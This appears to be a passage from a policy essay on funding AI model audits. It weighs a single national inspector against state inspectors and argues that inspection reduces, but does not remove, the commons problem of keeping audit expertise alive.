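Inspection costs much less per firm in a larger market. If a hundred firms used five specialists, an inspector that repeated ten reviews a year would cost 6m, or 0.06m per firm. The full price would be 0.41m, and every firm would still come out ahead. This is a good argument for one national inspector rather than one in each state. States also have a reason to leave the work to one another. If Illinois paid for an inspector that exposed a poor audit of a widely used model, people in the other 49 states would benefit without contributing.

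However, a single national inspector brings back the problem of relying on one overseer. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Commerce Department's inspectors became lenient, states could not impose their own audits to compensate. Several smaller inspectors would waste some money on duplicate work, but one might notice problems the others had stopped looking for.

So licensing and inspection reduce the commons problem but don't eliminate it. They leave a smaller stock of expertise to maintain, held in one place by an owner with the power to make everyone contribute. This is an improvement on twenty firms that each hope the others will keep their reviewers, but the owner can neglect the expertise too. Like a firm that cuts its review team, a legislature that cuts its inspectors saves money this year, and the audits get worse without looking any different.

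Unlike competing firms, the inspector can hire juniors to repeat audits from the beginning, even when software could do the job faster, because its purpose is to find out whether the audits were right. The inspector's routine work would then give juniors the practice that firms no longer have a commercial reason to provide, for as long as someone kept paying for it.
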